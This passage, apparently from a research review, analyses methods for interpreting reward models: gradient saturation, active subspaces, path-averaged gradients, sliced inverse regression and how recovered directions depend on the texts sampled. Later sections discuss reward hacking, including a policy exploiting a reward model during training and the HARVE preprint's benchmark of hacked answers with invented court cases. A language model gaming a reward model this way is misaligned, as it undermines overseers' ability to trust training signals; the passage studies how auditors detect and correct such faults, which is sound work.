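We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often gradients saturate in a reward model. Nadaf's patching experiments come closest, but they don't use gradients, and they patch only one component at a time, so a redundant component can look the same as an irrelevant one. Testing directly for saturation would take little extra compute. Two forward passes and one backward pass give gradient estimates for all 64 components on a preference pair, while patching them took Nadaf about 30 minutes.

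### Squashing the score afterwards

Developers sometimes pass the score through a sigmoid or log-sigmoid before using it to train a language model, so that extremely high scores bring little extra reward. If $r_0$ is a reference score and $s = \sigma(r - r_0)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla s = \sigma(r-r_0)\,\big(1-\sigma(r-r_0)\big)\,\nabla r.$$

The gradient keeps its direction at every text, but its length is multiplied by 0.25 for a response at the reference score and by 0.0025 for one that scores 6 points higher. The gradient matrix squares these factors, so the response at the reference counts about ten thousand times as much as the higher-scoring one. Features that distinguish good responses from excellent ones would therefore nearly vanish from the spectrum.

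The log-sigmoid flattens only at high scores. Its derivative is $1-\sigma(r-r_0)$, which is close to 1 for very low scores. In the gradient matrix, a response 6 points below the reference gets about 160,000 times as much weight as one 6 points above.

An analyst who wants to understand the reward model can avoid this problem by differentiating the raw score $r$. The squashed score is the right choice only for studying the incentive the language model receives during training.

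### Small gradients during training

A similar factor appears in the Bradley-Terry loss, where it scales how much each preference pair influences training. If the preferred response leads by a margin $m$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ has size $1-\sigma(m)$. That is 0.5 for a tie and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so the derivative is about 200 times as large for a tied pair. Pairs that the model already separates well have almost no further influence on its weights.

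Nadaf's measurements of Skywork show how small the factor can get. The table uses the average size of the score gap on each type of RewardBench pair.

| Type of pair | Average gap | $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ |
|---|---|---|
| correctness | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| verbosity | 5.2 | 0.0055 |
| helpfulness | 6.4 | 0.0017 |
| safety | 9.4 | 0.00008 |

These figures are only a rough guide to training. RewardBench is a test set, and the averages don't reflect which response scored higher. The average training gradient over a set of pairs would also be larger than the gradient at the average gap, because most of it comes from the few close or wrongly ordered pairs.

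A near-zero training gradient doesn't make the score flat in the input. If $r = 3x$ and the two responses have $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, the margin $m$ is 6 and the training gradient has nearly vanished, but the slope of the score is 3 everywhere. Input gradients shrink with the training gradient only if an analyst differentiates the loss, instead of the score, with respect to the text, which multiplies every input gradient by $1-\sigma(m)$.

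Training can leave a feature with little influence on the score even when the feature matters. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset are both correct and polite, and the model learns to recognise correctness first. Once correctness alone gives a margin of 6, the model learns almost nothing about politeness from these pairs. The slope along politeness would then be small because the model has barely learned to reward it, and a large change in politeness wouldn't move the score much either.

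### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to handle saturation, since the path from the baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the input $\mathbf{x}$ can also cross the steep part of the function. As a formula, the attribution to coordinate $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

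For $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline at 0 to the input at 2, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

The method also gives credit to redundant features. For $\min(1, a+b)$, the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ reaches the cap halfway, and each refusal gets one half. But the split depends on the path, and raising $a$ first and then $b$ would give $a$ all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. That is a reasonable convention, but the resulting split doesn't show what would happen if one refusal were missing.

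The tanh example shows how path averages could repair the gradient matrix. The average gradient along a line from any input with $x_1 = -1$ to any input with $x_1 = +1$ is $(1.0, 0.1)$. This matches the score at the sampled inputs, which is $1.0\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$, up to rounding. If the analyst replaces the local gradients in the gradient matrix with these averages, the top direction explains all of the variance. A path between two inputs in the same cluster stays on the flat part and doesn't help, so the analyst has to choose pairs of texts that differ in the feature, possibly without knowing what the feature is.

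Integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Most points on the path from the baseline to the input also don't correspond to real tokens, so the result depends on slopes that training does not determine.

The evidence that path averaging helps is mixed. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses gradients to select the connections a language model needs for a task. On a task about countries and their capitals, with 0.8% of connections kept, plain gradients scored 44%, gradients averaged along a straight path 75%, and gradients along a path adjusted to avoid saturation 83%. With 3.2% kept, the scores were 87%, 92% and 94%. On a task about gender bias, all three methods scored above 98% at every level tested. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it compared on language and vision-language models.

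*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports a less favourable result from a test in which the important tokens were known. Bastings and colleagues planted special tokens in three datasets so that the tokens determined the label, in some cases only in combination or in a certain order. Text classifiers trained on this data reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples with planted tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, so the first group must have relied on the tokens. Bastings and colleagues then checked what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted.

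On BERT, ranking tokens by the length of the plain gradient gave a precision between 0.87 and 1.00. Integrated gradients with a mask token as the baseline ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. On LSTMs, integrated gradients did better. Their precision ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 with an unknown-word token as the baseline, while plain gradients had a precision of about 0.5 in six of nine tests.

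The BERT result supports using gradients to rank the tokens within a text. If the output saturates, the gradients of all tokens shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. This fits another finding by Bastings and colleagues, that differentiating the probability instead of the score before the sigmoid made little difference to plain gradients. But a gradient matrix combines many texts, and the factor determines how much each text contributes, so good token rankings don't guarantee a good active subspace.

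### Taking larger steps

Another option is to estimate how the slope changes. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the gradient estimate, which takes one more backward pass. They can also split the change into several smaller steps and compute both terms at the start of each step. The table applies this to the tanh example, moving $x_1$ from 1 to $-1$.

| Method | Passes through the network | Estimated change |
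|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 2 | -0.002 |
| Gradient and second-order term | 3 | -0.020 |
| Both terms, in five steps | 15 | -1.72 |
| Running the model at both ends | 2 | -2.00 |

The single correction fails because the second derivative is also tiny on the flat part of the curve, but it still works as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate and treat values near 1 as a sign that the estimate may be badly wrong. Here the ratio is 10. In the five-step version, the second-order terms nearly cancel, and almost all of the improvement comes from measuring the slope at intermediate points.

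The five-step correction reduced the error of gradient estimates by up to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task for models of that size. In the hardest test on smaller models, the multi-step correction was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the compute.

An analyst can also add random noise to the input and average the gradients, a method called SmoothGrad. The noise has to be large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In the tanh example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average slope at $x_1 = 1$ only from 0.0009 to 0.0015, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to about 0.25. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate produces a noise vector of length about 32. If the coordinates have unit variance, that is half the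 typical length of the state, so the network would be running on hidden states unlike those it normally computes.

Nadaf's library checks for this problem by flagging patched states that lie far from the usual ones relative to their spread. The default threshold is a distance of 2. But in 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary state from a normal distribution has a distance of about 64, so an analyst would need a much higher threshold.

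### Comparing real texts

As the last row of the table shows, the most accurate way to measure the effect of a single large change is to make the change and run the model again. For a reward model, this means comparing its scores for two real texts.

Comparisons take more compute because each one returns only one number, whereas a backward pass returns a slope for every coordinate. Replacing the tokens of a 500-token response one at a time takes 500 further runs. Wu and colleagues instead use a gradient estimate, which would assign zero influence to a fully saturated token. They then divide each estimate by the total for its reasoning step, so saturation that shrinks all the estimates in a step by the same factor doesn't change their shares. Saturation that affects only some tokens would still distort the shares.

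Replacing tokens one at a time also misses redundancy. Testing every pair of tokens in the same response takes 124,750 runs and could still miss features that have more than one backup.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to rank the components and then patching the highest-ranked ones. This catches components that the gradient overrates, but a saturated component has a low rank and may never get tested. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they missed. Random subsets can reveal redundancy too, since a random half of the components contains both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time. The equivalent for texts is to delete random sentences, though a response with half its sentences missing may score low simply because it no longer makes sense.

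## Do the recovered directions describe the reward model or the texts it was tested on?

Because the gradient matrix is an average over texts, it depends on the analyst's collection as well as on the reward model. The following function shows how much this can matter:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + x_2.$$

Its gradient is $(x_1, 1)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have mean zero, $C$ is diagonal, with entries $\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$ and 1. The table gives the result for three collections that differ only in $x_1$.

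| Mean of $x_1$ | Standard deviation of $x_1$ | Eigenvalues of $C$ | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 and 0.01 | $x_2$ |
| 0 | 3 | 9 and 1 | $x_1$ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.008 and 0.002 | about $(2, 1)$ |

The function is the same in all three rows, and every row has a clear spectral gap. The eigenvalues are exact rather than estimated, so more texts of the same kind wouldn't change them.

Grey and Constantine (2017), in *Active Subspaces of Airfoil Shape Parameterizations*, call the input distribution a modelling choice and note that different choices give different active subspaces for the same function. They give no general recipe for choosing it, beyond matching the variation the engineer expects or has data on. Seshadri and colleagues point out that in computer experiments the analyst knows the input distribution and often prescribes it. For a reward model over text, nobody can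 write down the input distribution, so the analyst has to use a collection of texts instead.

### What sampling can't do to an exact ridge function

Exact ridge functions are an important exception, because every gradient is a combination of the columns of $A$, whatever the text. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) concludes that the active subspace always lies inside the span of $A$. Testing on a poor collection of texts can therefore miss directions that affect the reward, but it won't produce irrelevant ones.

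A test sample can easily miss a direction that affects the reward model's score. Suppose the score is $x_1 - 5\max(0, x_2 - 4)$, where $x_2$ measures abusive language and the penalty applies only above 4. If $x_2$ has a standard normal distribution, about 3 texts in 100,000 exceed 4. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 97% chance of containing none of them, in which case the gradient matrix would give $x_2$ no weight. Even if the sample contains one, that text adds only $5^2/1000 = 0.025$ to the mean squared slope along $x_2$, compared with 1 for $x_1$. An analyst looking for a spectral gap would probably discard the $x_2$ direction.

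The guarantee also doesn't fix the order of the directions inside the true subspace. If the hidden state in the first example had 4,094 other coordinates with no effect on the score, every collection would correctly give them zero weight, but the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would still depend on the collection. A real reward model is also at best approximately a ridge function, with small slopes in many other directions. Some of those slopes could be large on an unusual collection.

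### Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring texts

Methods that don't use gradients depend on the texts even more. A common one is to average the hidden states of high-scoring texts, subtract the average for low-scoring texts, and interpret the difference as what the reward model rewards.

Suppose the score is exactly linear, $f = \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $S$. Among texts with score $t$, the average input is

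$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} = t] = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \frac{t - \mathbf{w}^T\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\mathbf{w}^T S\,\mathbf{w}}\; S\mathbf{w}.$$

As the score rises, the average text moves along $S\mathbf{w}$, not $\mathbf{w}$. The two directions agree only if $\mathbf{w}$ is an eigenvector of $S$, for instance when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Let $x_1$ be correctness and $x_2$ length, and suppose the reward model cares only about correctness. In this collection, correct responses tend to be longer, and length varies more than correctness:

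$$\mathbf{w} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S\mathbf{w} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the analyst splits the texts at the median score, the upper half exceeds the lower half by 1.6 on correctness and 3.2 on length. The difference vector is 63 degrees from $\mathbf{w}$ and consists mostly of length, which does not affect the reward model's score. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at every text.

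Linear regression can undo the rotation, because it multiplies $S\mathbf{w}$ by the inverse of $S$. But with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal, which leaves part of the rotation in place. In this example, adding 1 gives a direction 18 degrees from $\mathbf{w}$.

PCA doesn't use the scores. In the example, its first component is 77 degrees from $\mathbf{w}$ and accounts for 95% of the variance of the inputs. Because length is correlated with correctness, this component also has a correlation of 0.71 with the score. An analyst could easily take this as confirmation that the component matters to the reward model, although most of the correlation comes from the texts.

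The components with the most variance can also miss features that the network has learned. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature could be identified perfectly from just the first two principal components of the hidden state, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four components were kept.

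Nadaf's concept vectors are also differences between averages, so features that go together in the example responses can tilt them in the same way.

### Sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression, a statistical method, is a more careful version of the comparison between high and low scores. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017) adapts it to functions without random noise, such as a reward model's score.

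1. Standardise the inputs, so that they have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance.
2. Sort the texts by score and cut the list into slices.
3. Average the inputs in each slice.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of these averages, giving each slice a weight proportional to its number of texts.
5. Keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and convert them back to the original coordinates.

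Step 1 deals with the rotation. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) states the general rule that, for inputs with mean zero, the average input at a given score lies in the span of $S$ times the true directions. Once $S$ is the identity, this is the span of the true directions.

The rule requires the linearity condition. Given the coordinates that the score depends on, the expected value of every other linear combination of the inputs must be a linear function of those coordinates. Normal distributions satisfy this condition, and so do all other distributions whose density is constant on ellipsoids. Glaws and colleagues prove that if the condition holds and the score is an exact ridge function, the method finds only directions in the true subspace, though it may miss some.

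Sliced inverse regression can miss directions that gradients find easily. If the score is $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel in every slice. All the slice averages are then zero and the method finds nothing, whereas the gradient matrix has an eigenvalue of 4 along $x_1$. A related method, sliced average variance estimation, would detect this direction because it compares how widely the inputs vary within slices.

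When the linearity condition fails, the method can also invent directions. Suppose the score is $x_1$, and

$$x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 - 1) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent of $x_1$ and has variance one half. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so standardising changes nothing. With very thin slices, the averages follow a parabola, and their covariance matrix has the eigenvalue 1 along $x_1$ and 0.5 along $x_2$. The method would report a substantial second direction that has no effect on the score, whereas the gradient matrix gives 1 and 0.

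This failure seems likely for hidden states, because language models represent features such as dates and character counts along curves, and these curves break the linearity condition. Inverse regression can then return wrong directions even when the score is linear and gradients would recover the right one.

Glaws and colleagues report a similar problem when the inputs are spread evenly over a box, and they warn that the resulting eigenvalues can be hard to tell from sampling noise. They also construct functions that depend on every direction even though the matrix in step 4 has low rank, so a sharp drop in its eigenvalues does not prove that the score is a ridge function.

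### Slopes where there are no texts

In the examples so far, gradients were safer because they came from the reward model itself. But a reward model also has slopes in directions where the texts never vary, and those slopes can dominate the gradient matrix.

Suppose correctness $x_1$ and length $x_2$ are equal for every text in the collection. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then give the same score to every text. If the training data had the same property, the Bradley-Terry loss would be the same for all three, and different training runs could end at different ones. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(5, -4)$. About 99% of the third gradient's squared length lies along $(1, -1)$, a direction in which no two texts differ, so an active subspace recovered from that function would have almost nothing to do with how the model scores these texts.

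*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can exploit this freedom to make a biased model's explanations look fair. The paper's proposed defence is to project each explanation onto the directions in which the data vary. In the example, the projection turns all three gradients into $(0.5, 0.5)$, so models that agree on the data get the same explanation.

The paper notes that finding those directions takes a lot of computation when the data is high-dimensional, and it leaves text to future work. At the embedding layer, the tokens may not lie on a smooth surface. The projection also removes information an auditor may want. The three functions score a response with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ at 0, 1 and $-4$. A language model in training may well write such responses, even if the auditor's collection has none.

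### The choice of units

The gradient matrix also depends on the coordinates. If $\mathbf{x} = T\mathbf{z}$ for some invertible matrix $T$, the chain rule gives

$$C_{\mathbf{z}} = T^T C_{\mathbf{x}}\,T.$$

Rotating the coordinates leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and rotates the eigenvectors accordingly. Any other change of coordinates can reorder the directions. In the first example, with a standard deviation of 3 for $x_1$, the diagonal of $C$ is 9 and 1. If the analyst measures $x_2$ in units ten times as large, its slope becomes 10 and the diagonal becomes 9 and 100, so $x_2$ replaces $x_1$ as the leading direction.

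Each parameter of a wing's shape has a range that engineers consider realistic, which gives it natural units. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* scales all inputs to the same range, and Grey and Constantine standardise them fully before computing $C$. Hidden coordinates have no natural range, and some have no natural units either. In a Llama-style MLP, you can multiply an internal value by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10. The network then computes the same scores, but the mean squared slope along that value falls by a factor of 100.

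For an exact ridge function, changing the units does not change the kept variables $A^T\mathbf{x}$, because the columns of $A$ change together with the coordinates. If the function is only approximately a ridge function, changing the units can change which directions the analyst keeps, because that choice is based on the eigenvalues, which depend on the units.

Standardising makes the slopes comparable, because each is then in points of reward per standard deviation. It also gives little weight to slopes in empty directions. If correctness and length are almost equal in every text, the texts barely vary along $(1, -1)$, so even a steep slope in that direction counts for little. The disadvantage is that the texts now affect the result twice, through the average and through the units. In the first example, raising the standard deviation of $x_1$ from 0.1 to 3 multiplies its eigenvalue by 900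 in the original units and by 810,000 after standardising.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who study feature attribution have argued for years about a closely related problem. They often use Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. Researchers disagree about how to draw the features that haven't been revealed yet. The interventional version draws them independently of the revealed features, while the observational version draws them from their distribution conditional on the revealed features.

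The reward model in the correctness example ignores length. For a response with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the interventional version gives all the credit to correctness. The observational version gives 7/9 of the credit to correctness and 2/9 to length, because a length of 2 by itself predicts a correctness of 4/9.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect on health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The interventional values gave no importance to body mass index, which the model doesn't use. The observational values gave it some importance, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

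They argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and they give one example for each.

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked ones to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision needs an explanation that is true to the model.
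- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, using real measurements of gene activity, and fitted a sparse linear model. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. A biologist cares about the genes and not about the particular model, which may have picked one of several correlated genes almost arbitrarily.

Gradients are the better tool for auditing a reward model, because an auditor is mostly in the position of the loan applicant. Someone using the model to learn what human annotators value is closer to the biologist.

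The dispute is still open. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one side argues that the observational version confuses association with causation. The other replies that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that don't occur in the data, which can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The same objection applies to gradients, for example that of $5x_1 - 4x_2$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are highly correlated.

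### Directions whose meaning changes with the dataset

After recovering a direction, an analyst usually names it by reading the texts that lie furthest along it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

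The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking documents and other objects out of pockets and bags. Each dataset alone would have suggested a simple and convincing meaning for the neuron. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

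Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A recognizable pattern in a direction's top texts is therefore no evidence that the network uses that direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mainly geometric explanation. The datasets occupy different regions of the hidden space, so the texts furthest along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Neighbouring sentences in that space also tend to be similar, so they share a pattern whatever the direction. Nothing in this explanation is specific to BERT, which is small and old by current standards. A direction that seems to represent "politeness" in customer-service replies could seem to represent something else in code reviews.

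Cardoso and colleagues point out that if two properties always occur together in a corpus, searching it for the texts that activate a feature can't show which property the network responds to. Writing new texts that have only one of the properties can separate them.

The result can also depend on which token's hidden states the analyst uses. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* computed concept vectors for Llama-3.1-8B as the top eigenvector of a gradient matrix and tested whether adding them changed the model's writing as intended. It kept the prompts and algorithm fixed and varied only the token position. Vectors for fears worked in 74.5% of cases when the hidden states came from the marker that opens the header of the model's turn, and in 10.3% when they came from the marker that closes it, two tokens later. Vectors for moods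 worked in 72.5% of cases with the opening marker and 99.0% with the closing one. An analyst who tried only one position could wrongly conclude that the model has no usable direction for a concept.

A result can avoid this problem if it doesn't rely on a sample of texts. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, so their finding that some reward models favour common words describes the models.

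### Directions in networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds similar directions in an untrained network, those directions aren't evidence of what the network learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests linear probes this way. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead salmon.

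In the first experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the hidden states of BERT. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. But they also did well when the researchers replaced BERT's weights with random ones, which they did 100 times, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, the trained model's middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

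A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and some of that information survives the random layers. A probe can then learn that "terrible" appears in negative reviews. The direction it finds reflects word use in the reviews, and finding it doesn't require the network to have learned anything about sentiment.

The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states of the language model Pythia-160m. The trained token embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers on top of them lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random layers was far larger than chance could explain. So the trained layers add something, but if they had been compared only with guessing, everything that was already in the embeddings would have been attributed to them.

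Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per layer and used it to try to predict which tokens activate the feature. In many settings, the explanations were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Accuracy was near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

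However, the features were different. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. The difference in accuracy was also clearer in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that a feature comes from learning. They do not conclude that all such features are artefacts.

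We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats these tests on a reward model. Because a reward model starts from a trained language model, a direction that is absent from a random network could still come entirely from the language model. To isolate the effect of preference training, an analyst would also have to compare the reward model with the language model it was built from, or with a reward model trained on shuffled preferences.

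### When training moves the texts

The dependence on texts matters in practice because developers use reward models to change what a language model writes. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, and developers usually penalize it for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

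For the linear reward and normally distributed responses, this has a simple effect. The covariance $S$ stays the same, and the average response moves by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,S\mathbf{w}.$$

In the correctness example, the policy's responses become longer twice as fast as they become more correct, although length earns no reward. The direction $S\mathbf{w}$ correctly predicts this change in the policy, even though it does not describe what the reward model computes. The prediction is reliable only if $S$ is the covariance of the starting policy's responses. The covariance of other texts, such as a benchmark, may predict a different change.

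With a nonlinear score, the directions themselves can change during training. In the earlier example, $\frac{1}{2}x_1^2 + x_2$, if the texts have a standard deviation of 0.1 in $x_1$, the gradient matrix gives $x_1$ an eigenvalue of 0.01, so the analyst discards it. Suppose that training then moves a response uphill along the gradient, starting from $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0$. After time $t$, the response has $x_1 = 0.1e^t$ and $x_2 = t$. At $t = 1$, nearly all of the gain in reward has come from $x_2$. By $t = 5$, $x_2$ has contributed 5 points and the discarded direction, $x_1$, about 110. Real text can't move so smoothly, but a policy can become more extreme over many training steps in much the same way.

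Weighting each original text by $\exp(r/\beta)$ can predict the later gradient matrix only for small shifts. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the weighting multiplies the effective sample size by about $e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$. When training has raised the average score by one standard deviation, 10,000 texts have an effective sample size of about 3,700. At three standard deviations, it is about one.

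The closest experimental evidence comes from small transformers trained to match brackets and complete code. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified the transformers' internal representations with dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared each simplified model with the original. The two agreed well on texts like those in the training data, but less well on texts that differed systematically from them. In some cases, the simplified model generalised better than the original.

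That last result could mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor replaces a reward model with a function of three recovered directions and checks how that function scores the policy's new responses. If the function gives low scores to nonsense that the full model rewards, the check will look reassuring while the policy exploits the full model. Periodically recomputing the gradient matrix on the policy's responses during training would reduce this risk, although each result describes only the responses the policy has written so far.

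### When an average over texts is what the auditor wants

One could reply that dependence on the texts is a strength of the method. An auditor responsible for a particular chatbot may not care how its reward model would score texts that nobody writes. An average over responses from deployment shows which features affect the score in actual use, and a steep slope that no user encounters should count for little. Engineers use the method this way, choosing the input distribution to match the conditions they care about.

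The same defence applies to some methods that don't use gradients. Chen and colleagues point out that observational Shapley values can reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed. A reward model might ignore a writer's native language but reward a style that native speakers use more often. The gradient along native language would be zero, but comparing high-scoring and low-scoring texts would show that native speakers tend to score higher, which affects real people.

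We think this reply is right, as long as the auditor describes the result as an average over those texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify the input distribution and the scope of their claims. For a reward model, that means reporting where the prompts came from, which language model wrote the responses, which layer and token positions the auditor used, and how they scaled the coordinates. An auditor could then report that "on 5,000 support conversations from March, three directions account for 90% of the mean squared slope," which someone else can check. That average can't establish the much stronger claim that the reward model depends on three directions.

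## When does a fixed subspace still work, and how can its failure be detected?

A fixed subspace can be useful even if it captures only a small part of what a reward model does. *HARVE*, a preprint from June 2026, uses one to stop reward models from preferring polished but faulty answers.

### Removing known faults from the reward head

The preprint introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that has a particular fault. Eight of the 13 kinds of fault concern law and compliance, such as citing invented court cases or omitting a necessary qualifier like "in most cases". GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked legal answers, and law students reviewed them. The hacked answers are only about 1% longer than the good ones on average, so length alone can't explain which answer a model prefers.

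The method edits each reward model separately.

1. Using 157 training pairs, find the three or four legal faults on which the model does worst.
2. For each of these faults, keep only the pairs in which the model gives the hacked response the higher score. On average, this leaves 9 of about 20 pairs.
3. Subtract the final hidden state of the good response from that of the hacked one, average these differences, and scale the result to length one. This gives one direction per fault.
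4. Compute the matrix $P$ that projects onto the span of these directions.
5. Replace the head's weights $\mathbf{w}$ with $\mathbf{w} - \alpha P\mathbf{w}$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the part of $\mathbf{w}$ that lies in the subspace. The researchers chose $\alpha$ for each of eight models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, and every chosen value was above 1, so the edit reverses the sign of that part of the head. At the largest value, 2.5, the model penalises movement along these directions 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it.

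The table gives the average share of pairs in which the eight models scored the good response higher. The fine-tuned models learned from the same training pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary pairs.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults used for the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other faults | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

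We computed these averages from the preprint's results for individual models. Its text gives smaller gains for the edit, 21.1 points on the chosen faults and 2.4 on RM-Bench. The text also reports an improvement on the other faults for all eight models, but three of the models got slightly worse. About half of the total gain on RM-Bench comes from one model, RM-Mistral-7B, which improved by 20.7 points. RM-Bench isn't a fully independent check, because the researchers took it into account when choosing $\alpha$.

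Still, this is a good result for a method that needs so few examples and no training. It shows that a few fixed directions can correct chosen faults, including in new pairs, but not that the whole reward is low-dimensional. If the score depended only on this subspace, removing the subspace would give every response the same score. The edited models still rank most of the other pairs correctly, so much of the reward must lie outside it. In RM-Mistral-7B, the cosines between the head $\mathbf{w}$ and the four directions are about 0.08, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. If the directions are perpendicular, they contain about 4% of the head's squared length.

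Keeping only the pairs that fool the model guarantees a positive average cosine between the preprint's directions and $\mathbf{w}$, because the model scored the hacked response higher in every such pair. The rise from -0.05 to 0.24 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the preprint's conclusion that these pairs better isolate what the model rewards. A useful control would build directions in the same way from ordinary pairs that the model gets wrong.

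The other argument is that the faults come from interacting directions. Removing only the part of each direction related to writing style lowered accuracy on the chosen faults by 0.8 points. Removing only the rest raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Removing the whole direction can have a larger effect than the two separate removals combined even if the parts don't interact. For example, if the hacked response leads by 1 point and removing either part reduces its lead by 0.6, it still wins after one removal but loses after both.

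### Where linear edits stop working

In *HARVE*'s terms, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the case of $\alpha = 1$. Like Nadaf's concept vectors, their direction $\mathbf{p}$ is a difference between average hidden states, scaled to length one. They removed $\mathbf{p}$ from the final hidden state instead of from the head, which makes no difference to a linear head:

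$$\mathbf{w}^T(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^T\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^T\mathbf{w})^T\mathbf{h}.$$

Across five reward models, this reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It reduced length bias in both directions. An older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

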